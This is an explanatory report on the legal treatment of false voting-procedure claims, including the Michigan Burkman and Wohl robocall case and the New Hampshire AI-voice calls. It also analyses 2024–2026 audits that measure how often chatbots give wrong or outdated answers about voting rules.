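Judges disagreed about whether the false statements in the Detroit calls were about voting procedure at all. On 26 August 2020 Derrick Thomas, a retired Detroit firefighter, let a call from an unknown number go to his answering machine. The recorded speaker introduced herself as Tamika Taylor of Project 1599, a "civil rights organization founded by Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl". She said that voting by mail would put people's personal information in a public database, which police would use to track down old warrants and credit card companies would use to collect debts. She added that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was pushing to use the records to track people for mandatory vaccines. Thomas gave the recording to a radio station and voted by mail anyway.

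Burkman and Wohl, two political operatives from Virginia, paid for the calls, which went to nearly 12,000 people in Detroit, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025). Their emails discussed how to "hijack" a "boring" election, Judge Anica Letica wrote in *People of the State of Michigan v John Macauley Burkman* (2024). Wohl proposed sending the calls "to black neighborhoods" in seven cities. When reporters asked about the calls, Burkman denied any connection and suggested that a group linked to the financier George Soros was trying to embarrass them. Two months later, both men admitted responsibility to a federal court.

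One part of the message was close to the truth. Khyla Craine, a lawyer at the Michigan Department of State, testified that the state's voter file lists each voter's name and address, whether they voted, and whether they voted by mail or in person. The state can share this information publicly. But the file also covers people who vote in person, so avoiding mail voting would not keep anyone out of it. Craine said the rest of the message was false. She knew of no case of police, card companies or the CDC using the file this way, and the police and card companies had better databases for the purpose. No vaccine was mandatory at the time.

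Prosecutors charged the two men under a Michigan law that makes it a felony to deter or influence a voter by "bribery, menace, or other corrupt means or device". The defendants argued that these words did not cover the calls and that, if they did, the law violated the First Amendment.

The Michigan Supreme Court ruled on the case, *People v. Burkman*, in June 2024. Chief Justice Elizabeth Clement, a Republican nominee, wrote the opinion, and all four Democratic nominees joined it, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Michigan Supreme Court sides with Nessel on question in right-wing robocall case*. The court held that the calls were not "menace", because Burkman and Wohl were not threatening to do anything themselves or to have it done, but that they could still be "corrupt means". However, the court considered that phrase too broad for the First Amendment because it could also cover an ordinary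 false claim about a candidate.

Clement narrowed the phrase instead of striking it down. If a charge under it rests only on otherwise protected speech, prosecutors must show that the speech was intentionally false, was "related to voting requirements or procedures", and was an attempt to deter or influence someone's vote. In the passage, which the Election Law Blog reprinted, Clement cites the *Mansky* footnote that the words "voting requirements and procedures" come from. Two justices dissented in part because they thought the statute could not be read so narrowly.

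### Procedure or consequence?

The court sent the case back to the Michigan Court of Appeals to decide whether the calls met the new test. Clement's opinion had made this harder because it described the calls as misinformation about "the consequences of voting" but adopted a test that mentions only requirements and procedures. The ACLU of Michigan (2023), a civil liberties group, had proposed wording that expressly included false speech about the "consequences of voting", but the court did not adopt it.

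In December 2024 the appeals judges ruled 2 to 1 that the prosecution could go ahead. All three agreed there was enough evidence for a trial on whether the calls were intentionally false and meant to deter voters. They disagreed only on whether the calls related to a voting procedure.

Letica wrote for the majority that voting by mail is clearly a procedure and that the threatened harms would happen only to people who used it. The test requires only that the false claims be "related to" a procedure, so they did not have to be about the steps of mail voting. The defendants warned that this reading would also make it a crime to lie about the consequences of electing a candidate. Letica replied that such a lie concerns which candidate a person chooses, not how the person votes.

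Judge James Redford (2024), dissenting in part in *People of the State of Michigan v John Macauley Burkman*, described the calls as "a stain on our republic" but would have dismissed the charges. In his view, requirements are the qualifications for voting, such as age and citizenship, and procedures are the mechanics of casting a vote. His test would cover a robocall that falsely said the polls would stay open three hours late, that people could vote by text, or that the deadline for returning absentee ballots had moved. It would not cover a claim about what police or card companies might do with a database, he reasoned, because that claim is not about how to vote. Redford also doubted that the majority's reading had a limit, and asked whether it would cover the sentence "Do not vote by absentee ballot, it is rigged". Letica's opinion does not address that question.

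One hypothetical leaflet says that people with unpaid parking fines may not vote. Another says that police will be at the polls checking for unpaid fines. Both could be lies, and both could keep the same person at home. But anyone can check the first against the state's election law, while the second is a prediction about what the police will do. Redford's reading covers only the first leaflet. Letica's appears to cover both, since police checks at the polls would affect only people who vote in person.

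Letica's reading covers more of the harm, but Redford's draws a clearer line, which makes it the safer choice for a criminal law. Speakers can check a deadline before they repeat it, but not what officials or companies will do with a database next year. A test that covers consequences also starts to cover ordinary arguments about whether mail voting is safe, private or worth the trouble. A legislature that wants to punish lies about arrests at the polls could name them in the statute, so that people know in advance what it forbids.

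The judges also had to decide what "intentionally false" means when the statement is partly a prediction. The defendants wanted prosecutors to prove that the message was empirically false. Letica held that the test was what the speakers knew. She wrote that a jury could infer they knew they were lying because the message used "will" to describe things that had never happened, and because the two men had lied about their role. As in Mackey's case, much of the evidence concerned the speakers rather than the voting rules.

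### How the Detroit case ended

On 27 June 2025 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the case again and gave no reasons. Justice Brian Zahra dissented, according to Casemine's *Refining Electoral Speech Crimes*. He argued that the court should clarify its test because the phrase "related to voting requirements or procedures" could cover protected political speech. He sided with Redford's narrower reading. He also pointed out that the *Mansky* footnote concerned wearing buttons about identification inside a polling place, which is very different from a phone call about debt collectors.

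Burkman and Wohl never went to trial. On 1 August 2025 they pleaded no contest to four felonies, including a count of intimidating voters that carried up to five years in prison (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Burkman and Wohl Plead to Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case*, 2025). Defendants who plead no contest accept punishment without admitting guilt (Michigan Public, 2025). On 1 December a judge sentenced each of them to one year of probation. The department said the deal was between the defendants and the court, and that prosecutors had no part in it.

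So no jury decided whether the two men knew their message was false. The appeals court published its opinion, so Michigan's trial courts must follow Letica's reading unless a higher court or the legislature changes the rule. A campaign in Michigan that knowingly makes a false claim about the dangers of mail voting now risks a felony charge, even if it describes every step of the process correctly.

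Elsewhere, authorities dealt with the same scheme without having to decide whether it concerned procedure. In Ohio the pair pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud. ABA Journal's *Lawyer and co-defendant behind robocalls with false ballot information* reports that the judge ordered them to spend 500 hours registering voters. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls, fined them $5.1 million, according to the ACLU of Michigan. Democracy Docket's *Court Rules Right-Wing Conspiracy Theorists Illegally Intimidated Voters in 2020* reports that a federal judge in New York found the calls "intimidating, threatening, or coercive" and more than an expression of opinion. That case settled for more than $1 million.

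These outcomes weaken the case for defining "procedure" more broadly. Laws on fraud, intimidation and robocalls applied to Burkman and Wohl without a broader definition, and the New York settlement was far more severe than Michigan's year of probation. Those laws would be less effective against a false social media post that frightens voters, since robocall rules don't apply to it and intimidation may be harder to prove.

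### A cloned voice and a disputed rule

The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire in January 2024 were also hard to classify. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged for thousands of voters to hear an AI copy of the president's voice two days before the state's primary. The plainest deception was about who was speaking. The voice urged voters to save their vote for November and said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans. The first claim falsely implies that voting in a primary uses up a person's vote for the general election, but the call never said so outright. The second is a political argument.

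The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false caller ID on the calls. New Hampshire charged him with felony voter suppression, under a law against using deceptive or misleading information to deter voters, and with impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls, but his lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it and Biden was not on the ballot. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge. Jurors don't give reasons, so we can't tell whether they accepted this argument or doubted that the message was false. The fine did not depend on either point, because the caller ID rule applies whatever the caller says about voting.

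In Minnesota the voting rule itself was uncertain. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, which won the Eighth Circuit's August 2026 injunction, had also asked state courts to strike down the 2023 statute that let people with felony convictions vote while on supervised release. In August 2024 the state's highest court dismissed that lawsuit because the Alliance had no standing, meaning no legal right to sue. The court therefore did not decide the Alliance's claim that the state constitution requires these people to finish their sentences before voting.

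The Eighth Circuit reasonably treated the Alliance's position as an opinion, since the constitutional question was still open. But a person on supervised release who hears only "you can't vote" may stay home, even though election officials would accept the ballot. The Alliance could avoid this by saying that state law lets these people vote but that it believes the law is unconstitutional. Voters would then know the rule that officials apply, and the Alliance could still make its full argument.

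### Five borderline statements

A small change of wording can turn a political claim into a statement of procedure. "Mail ballots are often thrown out" is a criticism of the system, and people can disagree about what counts as often. "Your county throws out any mail ballot without a witness's signature" states a rule that voters there can check. Likewise, "noncitizens are voting" is a claim about what people do, while "noncitizens with a green card may vote for Congress" is a false statement about the law.

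Whether a narrow law could punish a statement also depends on what the speaker knew and intended. The last column of the table is based on a law that covers only knowingly false statements made to mislead voters about who may vote, or when, where or how to vote.

| Statement | Which side it falls on | Could the law punish it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule under litigation: "People with felony convictions can't vote until they finish supervised release" (Minnesota) | Procedure, because it concerns who may vote. It contradicts the statute, but the constitutional question is open. | Probably not. The Eighth Circuit treated it as an opinion on an unsettled point of law. The answer could change if the state's highest court settled the question. |
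| "Mail ballots are often thrown out" | Political claim. Election offices reject roughly one returned mail ballot in a hundred, and whether that is "often" is a matter of judgment. | No. Letica's broad reading of "related to" might bring it closer to the line in Michigan, but prosecutors would still have to prove that it was false and that the speaker knew it. |
| "Noncitizens are voting" | Political claim. It concerns who has voted, not who may vote. A few cities also let noncitizens vote in local elections, so it can be literally true. | No, even if the speaker greatly exaggerates how often it happens. |
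| A joke: "Their side votes on Wednesday" | Procedural falsehood, if read literally | Not if it is plainly a joke. The speaker knows it is false, so the protection has to come from the lack of intent to mislead. A deadpan version that looks like an official notice is riskier. |
| An outdated deadline: "You must register 30 days before the election", in a state that has since moved the deadline | Procedural falsehood. It was true once, but a voter who relies on it now may wrongly think it is too late to register. | Not if the speaker believed it, and chatbots that repeat old rules have no intent to deceive. A person who knew of the change and used the old date to keep voters away could face punishment. |

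## How often do chatbots give wrong answers about voting?

Researchers who audited chatbots before the midterms of 3 November 2026 reported error rates from zero to 36%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they asked and what they counted as an error. Most of those who asked about voting procedure in English, and counted any false or outdated statement as an error, found errors in 5% to 14% of answers.

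### Two tests from 2024

Earlier chatbots did much worse. In AI Democracy Projects' January 2024 test, state and local election officials helped assess the answers of five models, including GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama 2. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* explains that the test examined a use the companies intended, in which a wrong answer could still do harm. Many other safety tests push a model to extremes to see whether it will produce something dangerous.

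Proof News reported that the graders judged about half of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 39% incomplete and 13% biased; an answer could have more than one of these faults. Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Some of the inaccurate answers were about political claims, such as Claude's evasive reply about fraud in Georgia, so the one-half figure doesn't measure how often chatbots make false statements about voting procedures.

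Later that year, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, asked five models about voting with a disability. Government Technology reported that more than a third of the answers contained false information and a quarter could "dissuade, impede or prevent" the user from voting. Companies have since replaced the models in both tests, so the results are useful mainly as a baseline.

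### No errors in 402 answers

States United ran its audit twice. In September and October 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries how to register to vote in each of six states and when each state's primary and general elections were. They checked the answers against official state websites and marked an answer inaccurate if any verifiable claim in it was wrong. About 23 of ChatGPT's 281 answers (8.2%) and about 15 of Google's 216 (6.9%) were inaccurate.

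In January and February 2026, the researchers added questions about polling places, mail ballots, candidates and vote counting, but asked only about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. They found no factual errors in the 402 answers they collected.

A test that finds no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. A chatbot that is wrong once in 200 answers will often get through 100 questions without a mistake. If a test finds no errors in *n* answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

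The rule follows from a short calculation. If the true error rate is *p* and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that all *n* answers are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the highest plausible *p* is the one at which a run with no errors would still happen 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 402 answers, that limit is about 0.75%, or one wrong answer in 134.

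But 402 is too large a number to use here, because around 2 February, partway through the test, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links. Such a list contains no claim about voting procedures that could be wrong, so counting it as a correct answer makes the result look more certain than it is. All 79 answers that the researchers collected through a Google account with a history of reading election-sceptic material were lists of links, as were many of those they collected in a private browser window.

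States United does not say how many answers were only lists of links, but the number can be reconstructed from its percentages. Its three figures for how often ChatGPT mentioned a state election website fit 15 of 17 answers about the nearest polling place, 48 of 143 answers to other questions, and 63 of 160 overall. The corresponding figures for Google's written summaries fit a total of 81. Together, that makes 241 answers in which a chatbot told the voter something, and leaves 161 that only listed links. The limit therefore rises to 3/241, or about 1.2%.

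| Answers counted | *n* | Highest plausible error rate (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, including lists of links | 402 | 0.7% |
| Written answers only | 241 | 1.2% |
| ChatGPT | 160 | 1.9% |
| Google's written summaries | 81 | 3.7% |

Both products' limits are well below their error rates from the previous autumn, so the improvement is probably real for questions like these. It is much less certain how far the improvement extends to other questions. The 241 answers came from roughly thirty combinations of question and state, each asked repeatedly, and a chatbot that gets Michigan's primary date right once will probably get it right every time. If the answers for each combination were always all right or all wrong, the effective *n* would be about thirty and the limit about 10%.

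An answer can also be free of errors but incomplete. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and the researchers recorded those answers as incomplete, not inaccurate.

### Harder questions

In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, set a more difficult test (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). They chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed, were in litigation or had caused controversy. They tested six models with web search switched on: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark.

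Each model answered 15 voter questions per state. Seven were the same in every state, such as whether a person can vote by mail, and eight concerned the state's peculiarities or recent changes. Another five questions per state contained a false or misleading claim, to test whether the model would correct it. The researchers asked every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses. The main accuracy figures cover only the responses to the voter questions, 900 in each language.

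Before grading, the team used official sources to list everything a complete answer needed, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model then looked for possible mistakes in each response, and seven analysts made the final decision. Analysts also regraded a sample of 300 responses, but the description of the method doesn't include how often the two gradings agreed.

| Grade | English | Spanish |
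|---|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Correct at its core, but incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or false | 12% | 18% |

de la Fuente and colleagues describe the 12% as answers that could meaningfully mislead a voter. Their own definition of an incomplete answer suggests that the true share is higher. They used that grade when a voter who followed the answer could end up with a rejected ballot, miss a deadline or be turned away. Some incomplete answers merely lacked a useful detail, they add, while others failed to mention, for example, that a voter without the right ID can cast a provisional ballot, which officials count once they confirm that the person is eligible. The share of English answers that could cost someone a vote therefore lies somewhere between 12% and 29%.

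GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini with 84%. The other four chatbots scored between 61% and 66%. Each score comes from 150 answers, so chance could easily explain the five points between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, or the order of the bottom four, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between the top two and the rest.

Four of the 150 combinations of question and state produced about a tenth of all the outdated or false answers. For each of the four, at least seven of the 12 responses were outdated or false, which suggests a difficulty the chatbots shared more than separate mistakes by each one. The rate of outdated or false answers ranged from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio.

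The models handled the misleading questions better. They refuted the claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in only 1% and 2%. The remaining responses mostly hedged. Most of the claims were about noncitizens voting, hacked machines, tampered voter rolls or fraud with mail ballots. This report would class them largely as political claims, so these refutation rates are weak evidence of whether a chatbot will give the right deadline. A language model did most of the grading, and people checked only a 5% sample. de la Fuente and colleagues call these results a best case, because journalists had already debunked many of the claims and each conversation lasted only one turn. A user who argues back might get a different response.

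### What voters type into Google

Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned the largest of the midterm audits from the consulting firm Dewey Square Group. The firm's researchers took their questions word for word from popular Google autocomplete searches and put them to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two kinds of AI search. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The questions covered policies, controversies and who was likely to win, as well as voting rules.

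Shortly before the election, the nonprofit's founder summarised the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Gardner reported that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The summary doesn't give the size of this sample, so the percentages come without a margin of error, and the total of 151,872 isn't a reason to trust them more.

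Error rates varied greatly by product. On voting questions, Claude gave outdated or wrong information in one in three answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Gardner does not specify whether the seven products counted equally in the overall error rate of 13.9%. If they did, the five products other than Claude and Copilot had an average error rate of about 8%.

Across questions on every subject, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. The rate for voting procedure was much higher, at 13.9%, but it counted any answer that was outdated or inaccurate, so the gap may partly reflect a stricter standard.

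An academic audit by Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, found somewhat fewer errors. Greene tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on election times, places, methods and eligibility. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that about 92% to 95% of answers were accurate. The error rate of about 5% to 8% is close to what States United found in autumn 2025 and to the rough average for the five better products in the Dewey test.

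### Worse answers in Spanish

Greene found lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so the gap isn't only between English and other languages. In the ISD audit, all six models gave fewer complete answers in Spanish. The decline ranged from 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to more than 20 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Muse Spark. Missing information accounted for nearly two-thirds of the overall decline.

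When de la Fuente and colleagues asked a basic question in Spanish, whether a person could vote by mail in a given state, only 42% of the answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English. They compared the English and Spanish versions side by side for the 25 questions where the grades differed most, to check that the gap came from the answers and not from inconsistent grading.

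The Dewey researchers measured how often chatbots failed to answer. When they asked Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the responses on voting were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An audit that counted only false statements would miss these failures.

### Districts, candidates and news

Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. In 48% of them, the chatbot did not name the address's congressional district. When it did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time, which could lead a voter to study the wrong candidates.

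By these figures, about 41 of every 100 guides named the right district, 11 named a wrong one and 48 named none. The error rate is 22% among guides that named a district and 11% among all guides. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity had the fewest wrong answers, but only because they usually gave no district. Ranking chatbots by wrong answers alone would therefore favor those that answered least often. Claude and Alexa+ were each wrong for more than one address in five.

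The sample also differs from the voting population. The United States has a little over 3,100 counties, so the total suggests roughly one guide per county. That gives a Texas county with a few dozen voters as much influence on the result as Los Angeles County. The 22% is therefore a rate across counties, and could be higher or lower if counties were weighted by their number of voters.

Forum AI, a company that has experts grade chatbots, reported the highest error rate. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The questions covered politics, healthcare and foreign affairs, so the 36% is better evidence of how often chatbots get election news wrong than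 of how often they get registration deadlines wrong.

A 90% figure from the same research has caused confusion. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, an Anchor Change newsletter article by one of Forum AI's own experts, says in its full headline that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time". The article explains that the 90% covers answers with any material flaw, including a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet, so an answer could be entirely true and still count toward the 90%.

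Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives Forum AI's accuracy scores by product: 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. Their average error rate is about 29%, well below 36%, so the scores probably cover all news subjects and not just elections.

### A test in Scotland

Chatbots may do worse on elections that get less attention from AI companies. Before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election, the British think tank Demos asked AI services about three constituencies. The services answered 34% of the questions with misinformation, Anchor Change reports. They invented scandals, gave wrong election dates and falsely claimed that voters needed ID at polling stations.

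The last two are false statements about voting procedure, while an invented scandal is a false political claim. The 34% rate combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often a Scottish voter would have got a wrong date, and it isn't comparable with the 12% or 13.9% from the American audits. Anchor Change suspects that the companies gave Scotland a low priority and would prepare for the US midterms first. That is plausible, but testing it would require asking the same questions about procedure in both countries.

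### Why the figures differ

| Audit | Test date | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News | January 2024 | Five models, procedure and political claims | About half inaccurate |
| States United | September–October 2025 | Two products, three basic questions, six states | 6.9% and 8.2% with an error |
| States United | January–February 2026 | Two products, basic questions, three states | No errors in 402 answers, about 241 of them written |
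| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Four chatbots, election questions in a news test | Nearly 36% with a factual error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Six models, ten states with difficult or changing rules | 12% outdated or false in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Bode and Groome, on Greene | Presented autumn 2026 | Chatbots and AI summaries, voting logistics | About 5% to 8% inaccurate |
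| Gardner | October 2026 | Seven products, voting logistics | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate, 5.9% able to mislead |
| Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | Six chatbots, addresses in every county | No district in 48%; 22% of those given were wrong |

The error rate depends most on what counts as an error. The same English answers in the ISD audit have an error rate of 6% if only plainly false statements count, 12% if outdated ones count too, and 29% if incomplete answers also count. The most comparable figures from the audits are ISD's 12% and Dewey's 13.9%, since both count outdated as well as false information about voting. The two teams used different questions and partly different sets of products, so their agreement is some reassurance that neither result is a fluke.

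The difficulty of questions also varies within a state. States United found no errors about Arizona, Michigan or Pennsylvania. The ISD audit a few months later included all three states, and the models made many errors in it. States United asked how to vote by mail, for instance, while ISD also asked what happens if officials can't match the signature on a mail ballot. Few voters ever need the answer to that second question, so an audit full of unusual cases will overstate how often an ordinary voter gets a wrong answer, though it may better reflect the experience of voters who have already run into trouble.

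De la Fuente and colleagues picked states where chatbots were likely to struggle, so they warn against treating their results as a national average. The Dewey audit covered close races, which tend to attract more news coverage and better voter guides than safe seats do. Its questions may therefore have been easier than the national average, though no auditor has tested this.

The ISD researchers asked each question only once per model and language, although a chatbot's answers can vary from run to run. This has little effect on the overall figures because the variation largely averages out over 900 questions. Sampling error on the 71% is about three percentage points either way, but it can exceed 15 points for a single model in a single state, where there are only 30 answers across the two languages. Asking once also can't show whether a model that gave the right deadline would give it again.

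An average across chatbots also probably overstates the error rate that voters see, because it gives each one equal weight regardless of how many people use it. About 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, far more than use any other chatbot, according to Pew figures that States United cites. ChatGPT had a lower error rate than Claude or Copilot in the Dewey audit, and OpenAI's model came first in ISD's audit.

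The number of voters affected could still be large. Pew's October survey implies that roughly eight million adults had asked a chatbot about registration, polling places or voting by mail. If each had asked one question and 5.9% had received an answer that could mislead them, about 470,000 people would have received such an answer. Many would have checked elsewhere or already known the correct answer, and some would have asked several questions. None of these audits tracked whether voters acted on wrong answers, so the number who lost their vote because of one is unknown.

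### What the companies say

Anthropic objected that the Dewey researchers had collected some of their answers through an API, which lets software send questions directly to a model without going through the website or app that voters use. Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards might therefore have been inactive. Innovating for the Public Good replied that an internal check had found Claude's API and web answers comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

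The objection is reasonable in principle, because Anthropic had announced that it would bring official voting information into conversations on Claude.ai, and an API test could miss that. de la Fuente and colleagues used APIs for five of their six models and acknowledge the same weakness. They entered the questions for Meta's chatbot by hand, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others. The best reply would be to put the same questions to the API and the app on the same day and publish both sets of answers, because outsiders can't judge from an internal comparison how close the two were.

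The Washington Post's results suggest that the API isn't the whole explanation. Schaul and Duncan appear to have used the consumer versions, since they describe links that ChatGPT and Claude display beneath their answers, and Claude still gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. Identifying districts is a different task, so this result can't confirm the one-in-three rate for voting questions.

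None of the companies that replied to the Post disputed its count of errors. Amazon said it had found the cause and stopped Alexa from making voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results, and OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them. Google said its systems automatically check claims against trusted data. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, did not respond. The Post discloses that it has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity and that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman.

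OpenAI complained to NPR that an experiment was unrepresentative, but it seems to have meant a separate test in which NPR's reporters pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates. The complaint has little bearing on audits of chatbots' answers about voting procedure, and the Dewey questions came from real searches.

The companies have a stronger defence in the timing of the tests. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that official voting data was live in ChatGPT for US users in every language. The ISD and States United tests had ended months before, so they can't show how well ChatGPT answered in the last two weeks of the campaign. The Dewey sample is from October, but Gardner does not say how much of it came after the change.

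Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that, in the company's own test with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of prompts and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. These figures measure how often the models looked for current information, not whether their answers were correct. Sonnet 4.6 also had web search available in the ISD audit, and 36% of its English answers were still inaccurate or incomplete.

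## Why do chatbots get voting rules wrong?

A chatbot that can search the web has access to the current rule but can still get it wrong. In the ISD audit of June 2026, all six models could search, and every one still gave some outdated answers and some plainly false ones. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark put Election Day on 4 November 2026, a Wednesday, which de la Fuente and colleagues give as an example of a basic error. The date probably came from 2025, when election day was 4 November. DeepSeek's model treated 2025 as the current election year in 36 answers.

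### Rules that changed

Three of the four questions that the models got wrong most often involved a rule that a court or legislature had changed in 2024 or 2025.

| State | Old rule | Rule in November 2026 | Outdated or false answers | What a voter who believed the old rule might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Counties could reject a mail ballot if the date on the envelope was missing or wrong | A date error alone doesn't void the ballot | 9 of 12 | Assume that an undated ballot already in the mail is lost |
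| Arizona | Voters had five business days after the election to resolve a signature mismatch | Five calendar days | 7 of 12 | Respond on the Monday or Tuesday, after the deadline |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness | 7 of 12 | Give up because nobody nearby qualifies |

Under Pennsylvania's 2019 mail voting law, voters must sign and date a declaration on the return envelope. Officials don't use that date to decide whether a ballot arrived on time, but some counties rejected thousands of ballots over it. In August 2025 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, ruled that these rejections were unconstitutional. The judges thought writing a date was a minimal burden but found no state interest strong enough to justify rejecting ballots, according to Votebeat's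 *Pennsylvania counties can’t reject mail ballots over missing date* (2025).

A month later, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled 4 to 3 that counties must tell voters if an error will disqualify their ballot (Walker, 2025, *Mail voters must be told of ballot mistakes, Pa. Supreme Court rules*). The ISD researchers had asked the models whether a Pennsylvania voter who makes a mistake on a mail ballot would be told and could fix it, so a good answer had to account for two recent rulings. Every model answered, in at least one of the two languages, that a date error alone could void the ballot.

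Pennsylvania's own website may have contributed to the errors. Its page about mail voting in the November 2026 election tells voters to sign and date the declaration and warns that a ballot won't count if they don't complete it. The page doesn't mention the 2025 ruling. A chatbot could summarise it faithfully and still give the answer that ISD graded as outdated, though nobody has traced the errors to this page. The instruction is good advice for someone about to mail a ballot, because writing the date takes little effort and a court could bring the old rule back, but it misleads a voter who has already mailed an undated ballot.

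Voters also have trouble keeping up with changes to the rules. Susan Kinniry forgot to date her envelope for a special election in September 2024 and was told by email that her ballot would not count. She didn't try to correct the mistake because a state court ruled against such rejections three days later, according to Mon Valley Independent's *1000s of mail ballots have been rejected because of Pa.’s dating rule* (2025). She later became a plaintiff in a case before the state's highest court.

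Arizona's outdated answer is more dangerous, because it gives voters a deadline later than the real one. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona Voters Have Until 5:00 p.m. on Sunday, July 26* (2026) gives the deadline for fixing a signature after the primary on Tuesday 21 July, which is five calendar days later. Under the old rule of five business days, the deadline would have been 28 July. For the general election, the deadline is 8 November under the current rule and would have been 10 November under the old one. Only Gemini avoided giving the old deadline.

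The old rule is easy to find online. *Are voters allowed to fix ballot signature discrepancies after Election Day*, an undated fact-check by Gerard, still gives the deadline as five business days. Official documents can mislead as well. The Arizona House of Representatives' summary of a 2026 bill describes a signature-fixing deadline of seven calendar days for general elections with a federal race. But in the bill's text, the Arizona Legislature appears to give those seven days to officials who check provisional ballots, not to voters. The summary also lists 4 August as the primary date for many local governments under the law as it then stood. In June, Muse Spark gave that date for the state's primary, months after Arizona had moved it to 21 July.

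The legislature adopted calendar days only for elections from 2024 to 2026. Voters are due to have five business days again from 2027, under a change that Votebeat (2026) described while the bill was still pending. The answer that was wrong in 2026 will then be correct, so a chatbot that has learned the 2024 rule will misinform voters.

Minnesota's change was simpler, and it was already two years old when ISD tested the models. A Minnesotan at college in another state can now ask an American roommate to witness the ballot. The models frequently gave the old rule, which would have required that student to find a notary or another Minnesota voter.

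### One answer for several situations

The fourth question asked whether an Ohio voter who missed the deadline to update an address could still vote. The answer depends on where the voter moved rather than on a single changed rule, and the move affects where to go and whether to cast a provisional ballot. Seven of the 12 answers contained outdated or false information. They often gave the wrong polling place or overstated the consequences of casting a provisional ballot in the wrong location.

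Some of these answers would have been correct for a different voter. The ISD analysts therefore graded an answer as false if it presented a conditional outcome as automatic. A voter who reads "your ballot won't count" instead of "your ballot may not count unless you go to the right polling place" may stay home. De la Fuente and colleagues call the broader pattern "false certainty", since the models often gave a definite answer without mentioning that it depended on the voter's circumstances.

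Some answers implied that anyone could return a ballot for someone else, a recurring error with a similar cause. Many states allow this only for certain people, and a helper who breaks the rule can face criminal penalties. In Pennsylvania, voters must return their own ballots unless they have a disability and have named a helper in writing. A chatbot that leaves out these limits could get both the voter and the helper into trouble.

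### Details lost in a broader question

Some models stated a rule correctly when asked about it directly but left it out of answers to broader questions where it mattered. Utah's mail ballots have a field for four digits from the voter's ID, which voters are supposed to fill in. In 2026, a ballot without the digits could still count if officials verified the signature.

When the researchers asked directly what happens if a voter leaves the field blank, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three other questions about mail voting in Utah, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those nine explained the signature check.

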